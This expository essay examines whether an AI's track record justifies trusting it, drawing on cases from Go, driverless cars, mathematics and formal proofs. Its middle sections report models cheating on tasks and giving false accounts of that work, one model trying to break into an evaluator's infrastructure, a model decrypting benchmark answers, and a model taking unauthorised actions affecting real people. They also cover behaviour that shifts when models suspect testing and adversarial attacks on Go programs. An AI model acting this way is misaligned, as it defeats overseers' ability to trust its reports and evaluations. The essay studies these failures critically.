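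Waymo argues that its crash rates could not be so low if its cars failed in many of the difficult situations that people meet in a lifetime of driving. This holds for situations that come up often, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. But a car can handle a situation badly every time and hardly change its crash rate if that situation comes up only once in a million miles. A passenger watching the car drive through the cones might have reasoned that a car with 82% fewer injury crashes must be driving correctly, but that statistic, though true, was about other roads.

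A track record measures only the kinds of failure that someone decided to count, so crash statistics miss some failures of driverless cars. SFist (2026) describes a CNN investigation which found that these cars were creating new problems for city agencies and emergency responders, whatever their effect on serious injuries.

### Winning on average and losing to a trick

Road closures are rare and don't target particular cars, but an opponent in a game can search for a program's weakest point and exploit it every time. This calls for two measures of performance. Average-case performance is the failure rate over the cases that usually arise, weighted by how often they occur, while worst-case performance is the failure rate on the cases where the system does worst. A track record of ordinary use estimates the average and may contain no information about the worst case.

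Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed how much a record of success can miss. They trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The method resembled AlphaZero's, except that the program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It played early, weak versions first, then stronger ones that searched more. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

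The first attack got KataGo to pass too early, when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It worked only when KataGo did little or no searching, and the researchers blocked it with a simple restriction on passing. A new attacker that they trained against the repaired program found a much more serious weakness.

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, because the opponent can never fill both. The attacker makes a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe until it can no longer save it, and then loses so many stones that it loses the game.

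This attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of the time with ten million simulations per move, far more than it needs to beat any human. The attacker is otherwise a terrible Go player. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so a single ranking from weak to strong can't describe these results.

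The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other strong programs that lose to the same kind of attack as KataGo, including FineArt and ELF OpenGo. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. By the exact version of the rule of three, that record put its chance of losing such a game below 14%. There is no reason to think the estimate was wrong, but it applied to games against professionals who weren't trying to make the program build rings.

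A track record can miss a weakness this large. Suppose ring positions decide one ordinary game in a million and KataGo loses every such game. Its overall win rate falls by 0.0001 of a percentage point, which nobody would detect. But an opponent who can create a ring position in every game beats it nearly every time. The program's ability is the same in both cases, but in the second the opponent chooses the positions.

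Human experts can learn the attack and use it without a computer's help, and can easily teach a novice to defend against it. A modest club player watching one of these games could see that the ring is about to die while KataGo plays on as though it were safe. Judging by KataGo's record, the player should trust KataGo, but the player is right. Premise 1 is still true of KataGo on average, but it is false in this kind of position, where the weaker player has good reasons for disagreeing.

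### Attempts to repair KataGo

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to fix the weakness after people had found it. Fixing it ought to have been easy, since the program was already so strong and the weakness was clear enough to explain to a beginner.

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers had been trying the most direct defense, which was to start a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions containing rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. But when researchers trained an attacker further against the December 2023 network, it won 65% of games with KataGo playing at a superhuman setting. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that it still won 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. The developers added the new positions to the training. Another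 attacker then used a larger, more elongated ring to beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even at the higher search setting.

The researchers also found an attack that did not use a ring. KataGo would give away two stones, playing as if it could capture one back, when a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network's input included the moves the rule prohibited.

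The second approach was a nine-round arms race, in which the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version beat all the earlier attackers in most of their games. A newly trained attacker, using less than 5% as much computing power as the defence, beat it 81% of the time when KataGo used less search but still played at a superhuman level. The defence held up better against that attacker with more search, but another attacker still won 42% of games at the highest setting the researchers tried. All the attackers in the nine rounds used rings, with differences a human defender would barely notice, but KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning what they had in common.

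For the third approach, the team trained a new program of professional strength using a vision transformer instead of the type of network the other programs share. It had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that only plays a copy of itself may see too little variety, and it can settle on a way of judging whether stones are safe that works for ordinary shapes but fails completely for loops.

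It is less clear how vulnerable KataGo is in 2026. In the interview with Lantz, Morse says that the obvious versions of the attack no longer work, because developers have trained KataGo on the positions it got wrong. Morse also believes that many other weaknesses exist, most of them harder for people to understand than the rings. This is an experienced player's opinion, not a test result, but it fits the earlier experiments, in which a network could beat the attackers it had trained against and still lose to a new one.

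### Which results people count

Everything so far assumes that the record is complete, but people usually see only the results that somebody remembered, published or chose to collect. This selection can mislead them more than a shortage of cases can.

People remember brilliant moves more readily than mistakes. Almost everyone who knows about AlphaGo knows about move 37, but few could name one of its weak moves, even from the game it lost. Suppose a program makes 100 strange moves, of which 60 are sound and 40 are mistakes. If commentators celebrate half of the sound moves and remember one mistake in 20, people will recall 30 successes and two failures. They will conclude that strange moves are sound 94% of the time, when the real figure is 60%. Premise 3 depends on this proportion, so a list of famous successes is poor evidence for it, even if each one is genuine.

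Companies decide what to publish. American regulators require driverless car companies to report crashes, but not how many miles they drive. IIHS found 50 crashes involving cars from Cruise, a former Waymo competitor, and 10 involving cars from Zoox that a person would probably have reported to the police. Without the mileage, it could not calculate either company's crash rate. The best public record of driverless driving therefore comes from Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its competitors' figures might look better or worse.

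Selection can also make a machine look worse than it is. Until the rules changed in 2025, a driverless car that scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot was officially counted as having crashed. Human drivers don't report about half of their crashes, or about a third of those that cause injury. After discarding duplicate and irrelevant reports, the IIHS researchers had 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, some of them with a person supervising. They judged that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have reported them. Comparing the raw counts would therefore have greatly overstated the machines' crash rate relative to that of human drivers. But the corrected rate depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes an ordinary driver would report.

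Whoever chooses the test cases has a similar influence. Deliberately hard cases, like the Go endgames that KataGo sometimes lost, make a system look worse, but a developer is more likely to be tempted to make it look better. A system that fails on 12% of questions has only about a 2% chance of a perfect score on a set of 30. If its developer tries 20 such sets, the chance of at least one perfect score is about 35%. Anyone who sees only that perfect set will apply the rule of three and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than 10% of the time. Nobody has falsified any answers, and a reader can catch the error only by knowing about the other 19 sets.

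## When the system is trained on the test or knows it is being tested

Even a complete record can mislead if training rewarded the system for something slightly different from what people wanted, or if the system can tell a test from real work.

For Go programs, the reward mostly matches the goal, because the rules define a win and people only want the program to win. Apart from oddities such as the scoring rule behind the first attack on KataGo, a program can't earn more reward without playing better Go.

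In most other work the check is a *proxy*, something people can measure that usually accompanies what they want. A coding exercise counts as solved when the code passes a set of tests, even if the code is wrong, and a chatbot's answer counts as good when a rater approves of it, even if the answer is false.

### Passing the check without doing the task

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that the designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, that move 37 was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. When the reward is only a proxy, a baffling strategy that scores well may be a good one that people never discovered, or a bad one that scores well because it leads to situations the designers never considered. They think we cannot assume that people will be able to tell which.

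A small experiment from November 2026 illustrates the problem. The AI company Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task that contained a tempting shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, compared with 57% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

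On a larger set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 looked much better. It cheated about 10% of the time on average and almost never on most tasks, while the next best model cheated about 30% of the time. peralice skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating and at first suspected the grader was wrong, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. On a closer look, the account was false: it gave numbers slightly different from those in the code, and the difference was enough to change what the solution did. peralice spent a couple of days on this work and calls the results very tentative.

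The UK government's AI Security Institute found attempted cheating in every model it examined for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. In one hacking exercise that a setup error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. If that had worked and nobody had noticed, the model would have received credit for a task that could not be completed honestly.

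Cheating of this kind inflates a track record most on hard tasks, where success is most impressive. Suppose a system can solve 95 of 100 easy tasks and 10 of 100 hard ones without cheating. Whenever it can't solve a task, it has a one in five chance of finding a shortcut that nobody detects. On average, it gets credit for 96 easy tasks and 28 hard ones. Only one of the 96 easy successes is false, but 18 of the 28 hard ones are.

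AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they know of no successful cheating in those results. This safeguard is useful, but it depends on reviewers recognising cheating. Hiding the answers doesn't always work either. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a web-search test and decrypted its answers.

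### When a model suspects a test

Saying that a model suspects a test here means only that its written reasoning or internal activity treats the situation as a test. Recent models often suspect tests. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

Anthropic's audits drew on the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored high for treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic had said in June that Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was "not always verbalized", so reading a model's reasoning will miss some of it.

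This weakens a record because the rule of three assumes that later cases resemble the ones people checked. If a model can tell tests from real use and has only been checked in tests, its record may put a tight limit on its failure rate in tests without limiting the rate in real use, and running more tests won't change that. Waymo's record doesn't have this gap, because its miles are real trips with passengers.

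A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't alone show that it acts differently outside tests. A careful driver may notice a police car and keep driving as before. The 96% figure also covers only tests. If Mythos 5.2 raised the same question as often in its ordinary work, its suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often the awareness occurs but hardly estimates how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction.

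It isn't obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it believes it is being tested. In another AISI test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. This belief went along with worse conduct. But the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief may therefore not explain what it did, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when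 the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Changing only the cue can help separate these explanations. In the task where Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the cheating rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. This is some direct evidence that one model behaves differently when told it is being tested, though it comes from a single artificial task. Testing Fable 5.2 only with the added line would have underestimated its cheating rate without the line by a factor of almost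 five.

### Good behaviour from friendly and unfriendly agents

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom raised the more general worry that we can't tell whether an AI is friendly from its good behaviour under observation. He was responding to the idea of keeping a powerful AI in a controlled environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. He argued that a friendly AI would behave well because it is friendly, but an unfriendly one that was intelligent enough would also behave well to get released.

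Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is unfriendly. If an unfriendly system would pass every test, just as a friendly one would, the chance is still 10% however many tests the system passes.

The best reply accepts this logic but questions whether real systems are that good at pretending. An unfriendly system would have to recognise every test and never slip. If it had an independent 1% chance of slipping in each test, it would have only a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 tests. The observer's 10% probability that the system is unfriendly would then fall below 0.1%. Developers also build systems in stages, so a weaker version would probably try to deceive people before it was skilled enough to succeed, and somebody would catch it.

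This reply works well against clumsy deception but doesn't work against flawless deception. If one unfriendly system in ten were flawless, the observer's 10% probability that the system is unfriendly would fall to about 1.2% after those 500 tests, and further testing could never bring it below 1.1%. Bostrom also anticipated the appeal to earlier versions. He imagined decades in which smarter systems have fewer accidents, until people conclude that greater intelligence means greater safety. The track record behind that conclusion would be genuine, but the conclusion could fail once a system became able to plan around its observers.

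To get below that floor, people need evidence other than good behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses such evidence in arguing that severe hidden misalignment, meaning undetected goals that conflict with the developer's, is very unlikely in the company's models. Besides assessments of the models themselves, the report draws on how Anthropic trained them, experience with earlier models and the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

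Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but most of these weaken if models are better at concealment than people think. Anthropic lists that possibility as a limitation of its case, and also that models may know they are being tested more often than it believes.

### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

Farquhar and colleagues propose changing the training so that a system has less to gain from strategies its overseers can't follow. They focus on *multi-step reward hacking*, in which at least two steps work together to earn a reward that neither would earn alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it adjusts each action to increase the total of all later rewards. Leaving out the discount that often applies to later rewards, training favours the action at step i that maximises

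rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

Their method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgment:

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, made without seeing the outcome. An action that sets up a later trick gets no extra reward if the trick succeeds, so training doesn't reinforce the action unless the overseer already thinks it is a good idea.

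The team compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for making the tests correct, but not for making them cover the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass, for example tests that all had the same right answer. Its measured score was high, but it did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model had a lower measured score but did better on the held-back tests, so anyone choosing between the two by their training record would have picked the model that did worse on the better tests.

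In the second task, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although its rewrites almost never triggered the program that checked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, summarising the same finances more doubtfully for an English teacher than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

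The third task was a simple grid in which an agent earned one point for each block it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both into the hole. This raised the agent's score as long as it took fewer than 100 extra moves. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

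The overseer's estimate could be imperfect, but it had to be independent of outcomes. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden use of nationality returned. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks, such as flattery that a rater likes or code that lists the expected answers.

These experiments measure MONA's benefit better than its drawback. The lower scores in the coding and loan tasks were no real loss, because the missing points came from behaviour nobody wanted. The grid task gave some evidence of the drawback, since an agent with a poor overseer had to plan further ahead to do the task well. But none of the three tasks contained a brilliant strategy that the overseer would have failed to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues say that move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA, because its value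 surprised people. They don't recommend the method for current systems, whose potential for harm they think is still limited.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how many baffling strategies are bad and how much damage they do. If a good one gains 1 and a bad one loses 20, giving up all baffling strategies is better on average when more than one in 21 is bad. In Go, a bad strategy only loses a game and the reward reflects that loss, so there would be little reason to give up move 37.

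## From checkable to uncheckable questions: the conditions for carrying trust over

Even when a system has earned its record without cheating or behaving differently during tests, people may want to ask it something the record does not cover. Premise 2 of the argument for deference is that the record is evidence about the question at hand. When nobody can check the answer, this premise depends on *transfer*, which means that the system's reliability on questions people checked carries over to questions they did not. How much transfer a decision needs depends on how, and how soon, anyone could check the answer.

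### Grades of checkability

A formal proof can be checked directly, so accepting it does not require carrying over trust from a track record. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, generally by a computer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). *KI soll berühmtestes Problem der Mathematik gelöst haben* (Garud, 2026) puts its length at more than 250,000 ordinary pages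 and reports that even its author does not fully understand it yet. Within about two days the Lean community ran several checks and issued a joint statement that the proof is correct, according to *Anthropicの数学者、「Claude」と共同で「リーマン予想」を証明したと主張 Leanコミュニティが「正しい」と認定* (ITmedia NEWS, 2026).

The proof is about as opaque as a proof can be, yet nobody has to trust Claude's record to accept it. Mathematicians normally rely on records. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), they cannot verify every result they build on, so they tend to use papers by people they know or from journals they trust. A formal proof lets them build on a result no matter who published it.

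Anyone who relies on a machine-checked proof still has to trust the checker. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. The proof checker Lean accepted it because of a bug. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a week-old version of a separate checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after somebody reported the Lean bug. De Moura concludes that checking with two independent programs still works, provided both are up to date.

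Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem people care about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written code needs several tests before anyone treats it as a proof. According to a passage of that post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the code in about 38 of 290 cases does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who trusted the paper's main theorem because it came with Lean code would be relying on a check of a different theorem.

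After a proof, the best check on an answer is an outcome that arrives soon. People soon find out who won a chess game or whether a repaired engine starts, so a track record builds up quickly, and trust only has to carry over from past cases to similar new ones.

A track record is harder to build when outcomes arrive late. A hospital may want to know whether a treatment will keep a patient alive for ten years, but software released this year has no ten-year-old predictions to score. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that it errs in fewer than 1% of cases would take about 300 predictions without an error. The software would also have to go without updates for the ten years it took to score them. Developers can instead test a new system on old cases, but only if none of the outcomes were in its training data.

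Some questions have no agreed outcome. Waiting will not reveal whether a prison sentence was just, because people disagree about what would show that it was.

These grades apply to questions, not whole fields. Medicine contains all of them: whether a dose is correct, which anyone can verify by arithmetic; whether a fever will fall overnight; whether a patient will be alive in ten years; and whether four extra months were worth the side effects. A system described as "superhuman at medicine" could have an excellent record on the first two and none on the others.

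### An eclipse in 2130

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to decide which expert to trust: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as credentials, signs of bias, and past track records. He thinks track records may be the best evidence. The puzzle is how a novice can use them, since a novice doesn't know the right answers to score an expert's past answers against.

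Goldman's solution is that novices may later be able to check a claim that they cannot check now. In his example, ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. If somebody repeatedly makes statements like this and turns out to be right, novices can infer that the person has special information and a good method for using it. They can infer this without knowing what the method is, so the argument works for an opaque system as well as for an astronomer.

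Goldman adds that many expert questions have too many possible answers for someone to keep guessing correctly by luck. A guesser would get three yes-or-no questions in a row right one time in eight, but would pick the right medicine out of 10,000 three times in a row only one time in a trillion.

A run of successes is evidence of a good method, which is in turn evidence for the other answers that method produces. An astronomer who has correctly predicted 50 eclipses deserves trust about an eclipse in 2130 because the same calculation yields all the dates. That record is much weaker evidence for the astronomer's view on whether the universe is infinite, and a novice can discover that the methods differ by asking how the astronomer would approach each question. Users cannot ask an opaque system this, or at least cannot rely on its reply. They may assume, without evidence, that two answers came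 from the same method because they came from the same machine.

A good record in one subject is some evidence of reliability in another, because careful reasoning is useful almost everywhere. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) half-jokingly suggests choosing economists by whether they believed, when the idea was unpopular, that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture. Economists who found the truth in that confused debate might also find it in another. But a single yes-or-no question about archaeology is weak evidence of careful reasoning, and careful reasoning is only part of what an economist needs.

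### Where feedback can train a judgment

Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. In 2009 the two psychologists tried to establish when each of them was right. They concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that an intuitive judgment deserves trust under two conditions: the environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the person must have had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus that expertise exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

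Chess meets both conditions because its rules never change and every game ends in a result. AlphaZero's training used those results to correct its estimates, so the feedback covered what people now consult it about. Picking individual shares fails the first condition, because prices already reflect most of what an investor could learn from.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and gave them the disease. His predictions kept coming true, so a novice following Goldman's advice would have trusted him.

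Expertise can be patchy even within one job. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who are skilled at judging hard data such as unpaid invoices but much less skilled at recognising signs of fraud. People often don't know where their skill ends, and their confidence is a poor guide to it. A client who knows how auditors learn can guess where the weak spot is. With an opaque system, the best available substitute is to find out what feedback was used in training and whether it ever covered questions like the one at hand.

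If nobody can check the answers to some kind of question, no training procedure can use their correctness as feedback. Developers can reward raters' approval instead, but approval is only a proxy for correctness. Any real skill at such questions has to come from practice on other kinds of question, and experiments on AI systems can test how often skill carries over in this way.

### Who can check a moral adviser

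Moral questions are the hardest case because people lack the answers and also disagree about what would count as finding one. Goldman, following Philip Kitcher, calls judging an expert's reliability "calibration". In direct calibration, you compare the expert's opinions with your own. In indirect calibration, you use the opinions of other people whom you have already calibrated directly.

The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that there is no independent check on moral judgment. People can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but they can compare a moral adviser's judgments only with moral opinions, starting with their own. They learn little when the adviser agrees with them and count any disagreement as a mistake, so a moral genius and a crank could get the same score. Michael Cholbi had described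 a related problem in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007), which is that only people who don't need moral advice can tell whether it is good.

Passing a test on moral cases where everyone is sure, such as torturing someone for fun, is weak evidence that an adviser is good at hard moral questions, because almost every adviser passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99% of advisers who are good at hard moral questions pass the easy test, and so do 90% of those who are bad at them. An observer who was 50% confident that an adviser was good at hard questions should be about 52% confident after it passes.

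David Enoch offers a better reply in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He describes a person who tends to think their country's wars are justified when they begin, but later comes to think they were not. A friend thought each war was unjustified from the start. When the next war comes, it seems reasonable to go along with the friend. The case resembles Goldman's eclipse example, except that the person checks the friend's record against their own later judgment instead of the sky.

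Enoch's friend has a track record of a sort. Its value depends on the person's later judgments being better than their early ones, which is plausible if they know more by then and have calmed down. It also depends on the friend not having caused the change of mind. A persuasive AI adviser that the person consults every day would have trouble meeting that condition, since the person's later agreement might only show how persuasive the adviser is.

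Much of what people call moral advice is also factual. Whether a sanctions policy is right depends partly on who will go hungry, and people can check an adviser's predictions about that. McGrath's and Cholbi's arguments apply to the moral questions that remain once the facts are settled. On those questions, a system's record in mathematics or medicine gives very little reason to defer to it.

### A bound with one term nobody can measure

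Computer scientists have a precise version of the transfer problem. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the standard result in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It covers a system that answers yes-or-no questions, was checked on questions from a source S, and now faces questions from a target T. In words, its error rate on the target is at most its error rate on the source, plus a measure of how different the two sets of questions are, plus the error that even the best single rule would make on both. In symbols:

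ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the rule by which the system answers, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates on the two kinds of question. H is the set of rules that the system could have learned. The other two terms are:

½ d(S, T) = the largest value, over all pairs h₁, h₂ in H, of |P_S(h₁ ≠ h₂) − P_T(h₁ ≠ h₂)|

λ = the smallest value, over all h in H, of ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)

P_S(h₁ ≠ h₂) is the share of source questions on which the two rules give different answers, and P_T(h₁ ≠ h₂) is the share of target questions on which they do.

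To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On a target question, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or if h and h* disagree. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most ½ d(S, T). On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

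People can estimate ε_S(h) from the track record. In principle, they can also estimate d(S, T) from a sample of target questions without knowing the answers, because it depends only on where rules disagree. But λ includes an error rate on the target, which nobody can measure without the right answers. If the target is uncheckable, λ is unknown, and so is ε_T(h), the quantity they want to know.

Suppose the source error is 1% and the difference term is 4%. If λ is 2%, the system errs on at most 7% of target questions. If λ is 45%, the bound is 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin, and no measurement anyone could make would distinguish this case from the first.

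Chess endings show how λ can be large even when the inputs look the same. Without the 50-move draw rule, the stronger side can force a win in positions like the one where checkmate takes 262 moves. With the rule, it can't force a win in those positions where doing so needs too many moves in a row without a capture or pawn move. The boards in these positions are identical under both versions of the game, so d(S, T) is zero, but any answer that is right under one version is wrong under the other. A predictor's two error rates therefore add up to 100%, so λ is 1 and a perfect record under one version gives no guarantee under the other. In chess, people can foresee this problem because everyone can read the rules.

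The measurable terms may not help much either. A large neural network can represent pairs of rules that agree on every source question and disagree on every target question. The difference term is then 100% and the bound is useless. Transfer may still succeed, since the inequality gives only an upper limit and real systems often do far better than such limits suggest. But confidence in transfer has to rest on some belief about how the two kinds of question are related, which the record can't supply.

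### Ramanujan's formulas and his primes

Srinivasa Ramanujan was a clerk in Madras with little formal training when he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in January 1913. He enclosed pages of formulas, nearly all without proof. Hardy recognised some and proved others. He could not prove a few of them, but later wrote that they must be true because no one would have had the imagination to invent them if they weren't.

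That is a pure case of premise 3, and Hardy was right about those formulas. Ramanujan couldn't justify his results to others, but over the following decades mathematicians, above all Bruce Berndt, worked through more than 3,000 of them from his notebooks and found only a few that were seriously wrong.

Ramanujan wrongly believed that the error in his formula for the number of primes below x stayed small however large x became. At 1,000, the formula gives about 168.4, and the true number is 168. At ten billion, it is off by more than 1,800, and the error can become arbitrarily large as x increases. Hardy wrote that Ramanujan had found the main terms of the correct formulas but greatly overrated their accuracy. Ramanujan's theory of primes would be roughly true if the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, had no complex zeros.

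Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain the difference. Ramanujan could test an identity by calculating both sides to several decimal places, which would usually expose a false one at once. The formula for primes passes the same kind of test for small numbers and fails noticeably only for numbers much larger than anyone would want to count by hand. The feedback that trained his intuition was excellent for the first kind of claim and misleading for the second, although both were mathematics and he stated both with the same confidence.

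Anyone who had deferred to Ramanujan on mathematics in general would have believed both. Hardy took him seriously enough to bring him to Cambridge, but still asked him for proofs.

### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University also had an impressive record when he announced a proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012. In the 1990s he had proved an important conjecture of Alexander Grothendieck's, and other specialists had accepted the proof.

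O'Neil (2012) states the ABC conjecture in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*. It concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factors and satisfy a + b = c. If d is the product of the different primes that divide them, then for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples have c > d^(1+ε). Usually d is much bigger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, d is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. The conjecture limits exceptions such as 1 + 8 = 9, where d is only 6.

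To prove the abc conjecture, Mochizuki invented a theory called inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. The number theorist Ivan Fesenko started reading the papers immediately, but he and the people whose work was closest to Mochizuki's found them impossible to understand, according to Scientific American's *Math Mystery*. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto to discuss the proof with Mochizuki and concluded that it had a gap at Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A journal published by his own institute later accepted the papers. The blog post *Latest on abc* quotes Scholze as saying that his judgment has not changed, and Kiran Kedlaya, who spent years trying to verify the proof, as saying that opinion in the field has hardly moved since 2018.

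At least one position falls in between. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, argues that a theorem Mochizuki relied on does not provide the many distinct structures his argument needs, and offers a broader theory that includes IUT as a special case.

Formal checking could settle the dispute, but as of July 2026 it had not. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), Mochizuki describes five stages of translating the theory into Lean and says his group is early in the first, which covers the disputed step. He considers the logic rather simple and sees Lean mainly as a way to communicate it. A separate team in Japan, Project LANA, is also trying to verify the theory in Lean. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), many of its members still find the derivation of Corollary 3.12 unclear. The project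 has suspended judgment on whether the derivation has a real gap or the members don't yet understand the theory deeply enough.

After 14 years, most specialists have not concluded that they are missing something, although premise 3 tells people to favour this second possibility when a superior performer's output baffles almost everyone. Mochizuki's record did earn him attention from leading experts, who spent years on his claimed proof. Unknown authors often send out claimed proofs of famous conjectures, and few get that much attention. O'Neil thinks even giving Mochizuki this attention is generous, since it is the claimant's job to convince others.

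Counting supporters and doubters doesn't settle much either. Goldman points out that additional experts add weight only if they reach their views at least partly independently, and gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Likewise, a mathematician who accepts IUT purely on Mochizuki's word, or rejects it purely on Scholze's, adds no weight to the verdict they adopt.

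A respected mathematician has spent years trying to explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By contrast, the Lean community accepted the AI models' proof within days because a computer could check every step, even though the models' own user doesn't fully understand the result.

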